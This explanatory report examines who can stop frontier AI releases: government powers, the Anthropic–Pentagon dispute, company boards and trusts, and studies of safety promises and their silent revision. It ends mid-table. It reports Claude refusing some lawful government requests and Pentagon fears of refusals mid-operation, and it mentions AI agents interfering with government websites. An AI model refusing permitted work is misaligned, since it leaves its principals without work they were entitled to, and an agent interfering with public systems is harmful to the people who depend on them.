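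The delay is weak evidence about how the EU handles catastrophic risk, because the duties on frontier developers stayed in place. It is better evidence about how well a European law withstands pressure. The EU changed a major part of its statute less than two years after it came into force, before that part had been tested. But the change required public votes by the European Parliament and the member governments, whereas Trump ended Biden's reporting duty with a signature. The EU also set new dates that companies can plan for.

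The United Kingdom is good at testing frontier models but has little legal power to act on the results. Its AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, tests models with the developers' permission and has worked with its American counterpart on some of them. The Labour government kept the institute after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute. Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by September 2026, when a parliamentary committee called for comprehensive AI legislation. If the institute finds something alarming in a model before release, it can tell the developer and ministers, but it can't forbid the release.

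### Power to stop and reasons to use it

| Government | Power to stop a frontier model | Main reason to use it | Main reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No licensing law, but leverage through defence, trade and government contracts | AI agents have already interfered with government websites | The president wants to stay ahead of China |
| China | Registration of public services, and party influence over companies | The party wants nothing powerful outside its control | Growth, and catching up with American developers |
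| European Union | Fines, and orders to withdraw a model from its market | Most frontier developers are foreign, so strictness costs Europe less | European firms want the models |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | Its own testers can warn ministers | It wants AI companies to invest there |

An American president probably has more power than the table suggests. Biden based compulsory reporting on a 1950 law, and Trump could use it again now, but he lacks a reason to do so that outweighs competition with other countries. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton rejected a pause in September because other countries would carry on. Clayton compared the government's approach to its approach to aviation, where he said America promoted the industry and safety at the same time.

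Aviation is a weaker example than he implied. For decades the Federal Aviation Administration both regulated the industry and promoted it, and critics said the two roles conflicted. In 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people, Congress removed the agency's duty to promote the industry. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar conflict before the Fukushima disaster. Clayton's task force has one too, because Trump created it to keep America in the lead and also asked it to assess the dangers of pursuing that lead.

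China has the power to restrict AI and has shown that it will accept commercial losses to do so, at least over political content, where the party's interest is obvious. Its willingness to accept similar losses over a dangerous capability depends on whether its leaders come to see runaway AI as a threat to themselves. Xi's phrase about human control suggests that they may, but the tests the regulator requires suggest that they haven't made this threat a priority.

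Europe gives up less than it seems to by being firm with frontier developers, because most of the companies that would lose money are American. Europe postponed the high-risk duties, which would have fallen on thousands of European businesses as well. A policy is better evidence of a government's priorities when its own businesses would bear the cost, so the delay is better evidence of Europe's priorities than the rules for foreign developers are. Britain also has few frontier developers of its own to protect, apart from Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. It has still avoided legislating, which suggests that the hope of foreign investment can restrain a government almost as much as a domestic industry can.

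### Military use as a test of motive

Governments usually want military AI more than any other kind, and can most easily keep outsiders away from it. Whether a government accepts limits on military AI is therefore a harder test of its motives than its rules for chatbots. The EU avoided this test by exempting systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes from the AI Act.

The United States government and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use the company's Claude models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In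 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work.

Anthropic and the Pentagon both said they were worried about reliability. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, explains that Anthropic thought current models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse a lawful task during an operation, and the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments and classified documents. A careful military steward would worry both about an AI attacking the wrong people and about one that stops working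 when soldiers depend on it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against the government under a statute that covers sabotage by an adversary, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under a broader statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The dissenting judge thought her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant. The August ruling remained in effect.

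The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" doesn't prove that it planned mass surveillance or fully autonomous attacks. Many people would rather have elected officials than a company's executives decide how an army may use its equipment. But the demand's limits are only as strict as the law, and Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without banning autonomous weapons. The department could have let the contract end and bought a different model. By blacklisting the company instead, it made safety restrictions a greater financial risk for every other developer that wants military business.

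The US government wasn't consistent about the danger either. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was still working with Anthropic in June, three months after Hegseth moved to remove Claude from military work.

China has no public case like this one. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organizations to support the state's intelligence work, and a developer that refused the army would have little hope of winning in court. The nearest comparison involves limits set by a foreign company. In 2024, researchers with links to the Chinese military published a paper on ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built on an open model from Meta. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the model's weights were already public, so the researchers could use it without negotiating or going to court.

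The two governments' diplomacy on military AI also looks similar. In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting that it wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as weapons that learn by themselves and that nobody can stop once they have started. Few real weapons would meet that definition. In February 2026 both China and the United States declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain. On this evidence, neither government wants outsiders to limit its forces. The clearest difference is that an American company could object in public and take its government to court. This is a difference in accountability, and it would matter even if the two governments had the same motives.

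In November 2024, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that human beings should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader had much reason to hand that decision to a machine, so they gave up little by agreeing, and the statement is weak evidence of their motives. It includes no inspections and doesn't cover AI that detects incoming missiles or recommends a response, although a false alarm from such a system could lead a person to make a terrible decision. Its main value is as a specific commitment that either country can accuse the other of breaking.

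### What the US–China dialogue commits either side to

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their statements side by side, and they are nearly identical apart from the American use of "super intelligence". Neither statement defines an incident, names the people at each end of the channel, or specifies what one side has to tell the other. The statements don't require either country to test a model, delay one or share a result.

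Trump's interest in going further is doubtful. Four days after the visit ended, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, as Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports. But his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the November meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

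Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own.

Even a modest communication channel could be useful. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government would convince the other that it hadn't ordered an attack if an AI agent got into sensitive infrastructure by itself. Both governments would want to avoid a war over a misunderstanding, so the channel doesn't depend on goodwill. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for the same reason, although they continued to build missiles.

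However, a channel helps only if the other side answers, and the September statements contain no promise to do so. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined the call.

Governments also need to learn of incidents before they can report them to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need a domestic system that makes its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, which would cover some AI accidents. In the United States, Clayton's task force was still considering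 a federal reporting requirement in October 2026. Until there is one, American officials could know less than their Chinese counterparts about a runaway agent that Beijing calls to discuss.

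## Ownership, boards and who inside a company can stop a release

No American or British law requires a company to get a licence before it releases a frontier model, so the company usually decides for itself whether to release one. Its legal form determines whose interests the decision-makers have to consider, who can dismiss them, and who loses money if they delay a release.

### What directors owe, and to whom

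A board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves a company's largest decisions. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the form most large American companies use, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Courts rarely overrule business decisions made in good faith, so a board can delay a dangerous product if it thinks the delay serves the company in the long run.

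Directors have much less freedom when somebody offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Elon Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum.

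A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider other people's interests as well as shareholders'. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so a board that delayed a model for safety and a board that released it to pay for safety research could both claim to have balanced them. PBC status therefore protects directors who choose to be careful but does little to require care. A company can also give up the status. Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and had stopped being one by May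 2024.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must pursue its charitable purpose. The state attorney general can take them to court if they don't. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, so Delaware's attorney general legally represents "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains. But a nonprofit can't sell shares, and training frontier models costs billions, so in 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary under its control to raise the money.

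Many technology founders keep control of their companies through shares with extra votes. These shares protect a founder from investor pressure equally well whether the investors want to speed up a release or delay it.

### OpenAI's board and the 2023 dismissal

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to dismiss him. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had no seat on the board. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

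There is mixed evidence for the common view that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman over safety in November 2023 and lost to financial interests. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the board couldn't have stopped that release because it didn't know about it. In neither account did the board try to stop a release in November 2023, so the episode can't show whether staff would have rebelled against a delay.

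### The 2025 restructuring

Altman's removal and return prompted OpenAI to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to drop that part of the plan, which it did in 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns around a quarter of the new public benefit corporation, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, but it chooses the corporation's whole board.

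OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, after accepting conditions from both states. Jennings published a summary of hers, and OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The main terms are:

- The foundation's board appoints and can remove the PBC's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
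- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair can't be a PBC director but may attend all PBC board meetings, and receives any safety information the board gets.
- Within a year, at least one other foundation director must also serve only on the foundation's board.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to a material cut in its own rights.

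The rule about the mission is stricter than a PBC's usual duty to balance interests, but directors could obey it and still disagree about what the mission requires. One might vote to delay a risky model because an accident would harm humanity, while another might vote to release it because humanity would be worse off if a less careful company took the lead.

The boards may also overlap heavily, because the terms require only two foundation directors to stay off the PBC's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to impose its judgment in 2023, but it lost within a week, which supports his larger point that the nonprofit lacked real control.

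Ending the California memorandum requires both parties' written consent, but the foundation can give up the special shares that give it control of the PBC. The attorney general would get notice first and could go to court, but the memorandum doesn't give him a veto. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if a dispute arose. OpenAI might also ask them for easier terms. Fortune (2026) quotes one expert who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI did this because its structure made it hard to list on the stock market.

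Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued to undo the restructuring. He also sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. In May 2026 an advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The deadline was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that a separate antitrust question remained open and that Musk's lawyer was preparing an appeal. Because the verdict was about timing, an assessor can't use it as evidence that OpenAI kept or broke its founding promises.

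### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders set up a separate trust as a safeguard. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which trustees held a special class of shares, Class T, that let them elect more directors over time. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company intends to have five, with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy.

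The Trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. In 2025, for example, it chose Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The Trust doesn't run the company or approve models. If the trustees thought a release was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the board to stop it, or replace directors until the board agreed. Anthropic might release the model before they succeeded.

When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, a company owned by its seven co-founders received one share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority decides, four founders can outvote all other shareholders combined on those matters.

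Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the Trust, as Fortune reported in June. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, AI Lab Watch's analysis of the company's earlier founding document, concluded that most of the shareholders' power over the Trust probably lay in a separate, unpublished agreement. Outsiders therefore knew that shareholders could overrule the Trust but not exactly how.

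The listing seems to have moved much of this power from investors to people inside the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders get a new class of shares that carry votes only on limited matters. He also concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he sees it as a body for good governance and not specifically for AI safety.

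On his reading, the Trust is a fairly good check on outside investors and on founders who have lost their employees' support. It is weakest when the founders and employees agree, and OpenAI's board faced that situation when the staff sided with Altman.

### Compute contracts and the stock market

A developer still has to pay its lenders and computing suppliers on schedule while it holds a model back. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion, and it made an operating loss.

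Anthropic can still afford to delay a model. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and a private share sale raised roughly another $105 billion. The total, about $237 billion, is more than three times its commitments for the next year. A three-month delay that cost a tenth of one quarter's revenue would use less than 1 per cent of that total.

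A long slowdown would be much harder to pay for. The same $237 billion covers only about a quarter of Anthropic's total commitments, so most of the money has to come from future customers or new investors, and both will want the company to stay near the frontier. An assessor should doubt Anthropic if it says it can't afford to repair one model before release. It would be more believable if it said it couldn't afford to fall two years behind, though that would be the result of contracts it chose to sign.

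Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Public shareholders can't vote out the board, so they will influence Anthropic mainly through the share price. Employees can see each day how a failed test or a late model affects their savings. They could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares from the first day, but most existing shareholders have to keep most of theirs for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to a year. Many of the people best placed to report bad news therefore have a strong reason to hope none becomes public until the middle of 2027.

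A listing also gives outsiders better evidence and makes it easier for shareholders to sue. A listed company publishes its finances every quarter and can face lawsuits or penalties for misleading investors about serious risks. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a private PBC need at least 2 per cent of its shares to sue the directors for failing to balance competing interests, but $2 million of shares is enough if the company is listed. At the offer price, 2 per cent of Anthropic would have been worth about $22 billion. Such suits are hard to win, and people who own no shares still can't bring one.

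On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. Making the promise required no sacrifice that day. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as more cautious, saying that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow the general pace of progress only if the whole industry does. The two statements are compatible if the promise concerns the safety of each model and the filing concerns the pace of progress. They would conflict if Anthropic needed an extra year to make a model safe and a rival didn't wait.

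### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three large American developers don't have a foundation or trust that chooses the board.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who has the last word on a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation | The foundation's safety committee, if it uses its power |
| Anthropic | The Trust elects four of seven; the founders control the vote for the rest | The board, whose majority the Trust can replace |
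| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with Larry Page and Sergey Brin holding most votes | Alphabet's management and board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60 per cent of the votes | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Musk, through his control of SpaceX | Musk |

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to one. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, can delay a model, but his superiors at Alphabet can overrule him. Larry Page and Sergey Brin could replace Alphabet's board if they voted together.

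Webull gives the figure for Zuckerberg's votes at Meta and notes that Musk has similar control of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Either man could halt a release faster than any committee, but nobody else in his company could stop him from going ahead with one. Assessing Meta or xAI therefore mostly means assessing one person, including what bad news his employees are willing to tell him.

An internal audit team, whose members check a company's controls and report directly to its board, could help warnings reach the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that such teams check, among other things, who can approve a release, how warnings reach senior people, and who can override a safety rule. They expect these checks to cost less than model tests and stay valid for longer, because decision-making rules change more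 slowly than models do. But the checks wouldn't reveal a dangerous capability. Reporting to the board also does little good if the report criticises a founder who controls the board, and Gomez and colleagues repeat a warning from an earlier paper that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a company run by its founders.

### The tests in *Who Can Say No?*

A formal power to stop a release may not work in practice. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose three questions that every developer, investor and government should answer in public:

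1. Which people in the organisation have the power to stop a system, and who is accountable if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do if AI systems start building new ones too quickly for people to check?

An adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others could measure, and a stop that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation. If a developer has never stopped anything, Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather it say so than describe a process.

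The last test exists because people may hold a power and never use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

OpenAI's terms with the two attorneys general are detailed enough to put to the four tests on the first question:

| Test | What the terms contain | What they leave blank |
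|---|---|---|
| A named person | Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, as the first chair of the safety committee | Who answers for approving a release; the committee holds the power to halt one, not Kolter |
| A date | The committee's powers date from 15 September 2024, and the memorandum from 27 October 2025 | Nothing important |
| A number | A public report at least once a year on progress towards the mission | Any count of releases that the committee reviewed, changed or stopped |
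| A stop used or tested | A statement that the committee already had the power to halt releases | Any example of a halt, or any duty to test the power |

On these terms alone, OpenAI passes the test for a date, half passes the test for a named person, and fails the other two. It could fill the gaps by publishing the committee's decisions, so an assessor should look for them before marking OpenAI down. The terms also mention halting releases, but not halting training runs or models that OpenAI uses only internally. A separate contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety decisions. OpenAI has to show that contract to California's attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to publish it.

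On the second question, the attorney general is an outsider who can demand information and go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms, but he can't order it to hold back a particular model. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, as far as they can see, no laboratory has yet described anyone outside the company who can stop anything, and these terms don't change that. On the third question, the memorandum doesn't set a minimum time for the committee to review a model or require OpenAI to finish checking one model before it trains the next.

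Rosenbacke and colleagues don't claim to have shown that companies that pass these tests are safer. The number of releases a committee stops is also easy to misread. A committee that stops ten may be vigilant, or the company's engineers may keep sending it dangerous models. Rosenbacke and colleagues think it is more useful to count the decisions that changed after somebody objected, because that can show whether objections work before a formal stop is necessary.

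### When staff and investors can leave

A sceptic could say that none of these structures matters much, because a company needs its staff and investors more than its board. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but employees reversed the decision in five days by threatening to leave. An owner can also override a board set up to protect a company's mission. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission, but in 2022 it sold the brand's Israeli business against that board's wishes.

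The threat to leave worked so well in 2023 partly because leaving would have cost the employees little. Suppose an employee has $6 million in shares and would forfeit $2 million of them by resigning. If the board delays a model and the share price falls by 5 per cent, she loses $300,000, far less than resigning would cost her, so she will probably complain but stay. If the board dismisses a popular chief executive and the price halves, she loses $3 million. If a rival also offers to replace whatever she would forfeit, as Microsoft offered to match OpenAI employees' pay, she has a strong financial reason to sign the letter. A board is therefore more likely to survive if it delays one model and gives staff its reasons in writing than if it dismisses a popular chief executive without a full explanation.

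Legal structure also mattered at OpenAI after the employees had brought Altman back. Jennings and Bonta could demand that the foundation keep control only because OpenAI was a nonprofit whose assets were subject to charity law. Otherwise, OpenAI would probably have carried out its first plan.

Staff and investors are more likely to accept a stop if they have seen the company survive one before. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, bank supervisors use their lesser powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest. A safety committee that had already delayed several minor releases by a week or two would have a better chance of holding back an important one.

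## Written safety promises and whether they are kept

Written promises let outsiders compare what a company does with what it said it would do, whereas they usually hear about a safety committee's decisions on individual models afterwards. Most large developers have made written promises, first to governments and then in their own safety frameworks, which describe the tests they will run and how they will respond to bad results.

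A promise gives people little protection if it is too vague to break, or if the company ignores it or can quietly rewrite it before it matters. Researchers have studied each of these problems, but in different documents from different years, so their percentages can't be combined into a single score for honesty.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. It rated each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company will halt development if it can't put adequate safeguards in place. A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may consider" it.

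Anthropic came top with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to learn from their accidents. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies have already promised. A company that adopted the best practice Stelling and colleagues found on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. For instance, it would test its models as often as Anthropic promised to, hire outside auditors every year like the Emirati company G42, and have a board committee that can review management's decisions, as OpenAI does.

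A company can't easily call a safety promise impossible when a competitor has already made it. But a small developer has less to lose by promising to stop if a model develops a dangerous capability, because it may never build such a model. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered closest to the frontier.

The frameworks were particularly weak on how much risk is too much. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it didn't say how likely such harm would have to be before it held a model back. Two managers could release models with a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of causing that harm, and both could claim to have followed the framework. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating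 its own framework, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a developer broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

No company scored above 50 per cent on halting development. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its highest danger level, but didn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, so a company would do well with a good document that nobody follows, or badly with a thin one even if its staff were careful. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the safety report its framework had led people to expect. The scoring also required judgement, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for a version of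 its framework that it replaced in February 2026.

### Whether companies kept their 2023 promises

The voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained in 2023 gave researchers an early chance to compare promises with conduct. Seven companies signed that July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight promises included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights, and rewarding outsiders who reported flaws.

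*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13 per cent.

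The 16 companies scored an average of 17 per cent on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero. Only Anthropic published evidence of a programme to detect insiders who might steal or leak weights.

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on a question if they found no public evidence that it had done what it promised, even though it might have done the work in private. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything. Wang and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the companies made their promises in public and that each could raise its score by disclosing more. They acknowledge that a company might have a good reason to keep details of its security private, but for every question about model weights, at least one company had found something it could safely publish.

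Under this rule, a company that did everything it promised but published evidence for only half of it would score 50 per cent, the same as a company that did only half of what it promised and published evidence for all of that. The 17 per cent for model weights therefore measures how much outsiders could confirm, and doesn't show that the companies left five-sixths of the work undone.

The scoring was generous in other places. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Showing that the promises changed a company's behaviour would require evidence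 of what it would have done without them, which nobody collected in 2023.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the companies have since released many new models and replaced many of their policies. The evidence also predates most of the frameworks in Stelling and colleagues' study. The clearest lesson is that later promises should come with a reporting requirement, which the White House didn't include. Requiring companies to publish a report after six months, as Wang and colleagues recommend, would have made it much easier to tell a broken promise from one that was kept but not documented.

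### Silent revision

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it. A silent revision is a material change to a safety framework that the developer doesn't identify in its own account of the revision. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often this happens. Zhu collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, and he compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Across those pairs, he traced 710 commitments from the old text to the new or marked them as additions.

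Zhu counted a change as material if it altered one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- what triggers it
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- what the company will disclose
- what follows from a bad result

Replacing "we will" with "we may" is a material change, but renumbering a paragraph isn't. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's changelog or announcement would learn that the commitment had changed, and whether it had become stronger or weaker.

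Sometimes a company mentions the subject of a change but doesn't say which way it went. Microsoft, for instance, used to promise a discussion every six months of how its framework might need to improve. It changed the interval to twelve months and described this as "adjusting the update cadence". This kind of change counts as silent under Zhu's strict rule, because a reader couldn't tell that the reviews had become less frequent, but not under his lenient rule, because the reader would at least know where to look.

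In April 2026 Anthropic updated its safety framework from version 3.0 to version 3.1 and made five material changes. It identified three of them in its written summaries. For the fourth, it disclosed that it had changed how it used staff feedback on its risk reports, but not in which direction. It didn't mention the fifth, a change to the rule for when a model used only inside the company needs a risk report.

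- Strict rate: (1 silent + 1 partly announced) ÷ 5 = 40 per cent
- Lenient rate: 1 silent ÷ 5 = 20 per cent

Anthropic also published a redline, a copy of the framework with every edit marked. With the redline included, both rates fall to zero. A redline prevents a company from hiding an edit, but readers still have to work out which edits matter.

Zhu found 392 material changes across the eight revisions that came with some explanation but no redline. Of these, 64 per cent were silent under the strict rule and 30 per cent under the lenient rule. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, so Zhu left them out of these rates. Counting xAI's 88 changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71 per cent.

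Some of the silent changes removed important promises. OpenAI dropped a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing, leaving only an optional clause about outside evaluators. It did not mention this in any of the 12 items in its changelog. Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the pace of 2020 to 2024. It deleted the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

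Zhu also found that 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. When the 173 new commitments are included, that share falls to just under half of all material changes. Companies were therefore adding some promises while they loosened others. But a new promise to publish a report may not make up for weakening an old promise to stop, so the counts are not enough to judge whether the frameworks as a whole became safer or more dangerous.

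Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Under the strict rule, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Under the lenient rule, the figures were almost equal, at 33 and 30 per cent. Companies mentioned the subject of the change about as often in both cases, but they were less likely to say which way a commitment had changed when they had weakened it. They may have done this deliberately, or the people who wrote the announcements may have been proudest of the new parts.

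These numbers depend heavily on how one reads a changelog. Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped with the first round of coding. Zhu wrote the rules and decided the disputed cases, and no other person coded the documents independently. He had Claude models repeat the work as a check, but they agreed with him only moderately on whether a company had fully or partly announced a change. When he re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 per cent to 30, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64, so the strict rate is safer to quote. Even the strict rate lacks a baseline, because nobody has measured silent revision in comparable documents such as airlines' safety manuals.

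Readers can do a rough version of Zhu's check by comparing two versions of a document and looking for numbers that were removed and for "will" changed to "may". They need to save the old version first, because companies sometimes replace a file without giving it a new version label. Zhu found nine such cases. Most of the differences were trivial, but one narrowed Meta's whole framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones.

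### Anthropic's promise to pause

A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if stated safeguards are not in place. Anthropic's is the best-known example. It was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for instance, was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Zhu quotes the successive versions:

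| Version | What Anthropic promised if safeguards weren't ready |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release whenever it couldn't comply with the procedures for the relevant level |
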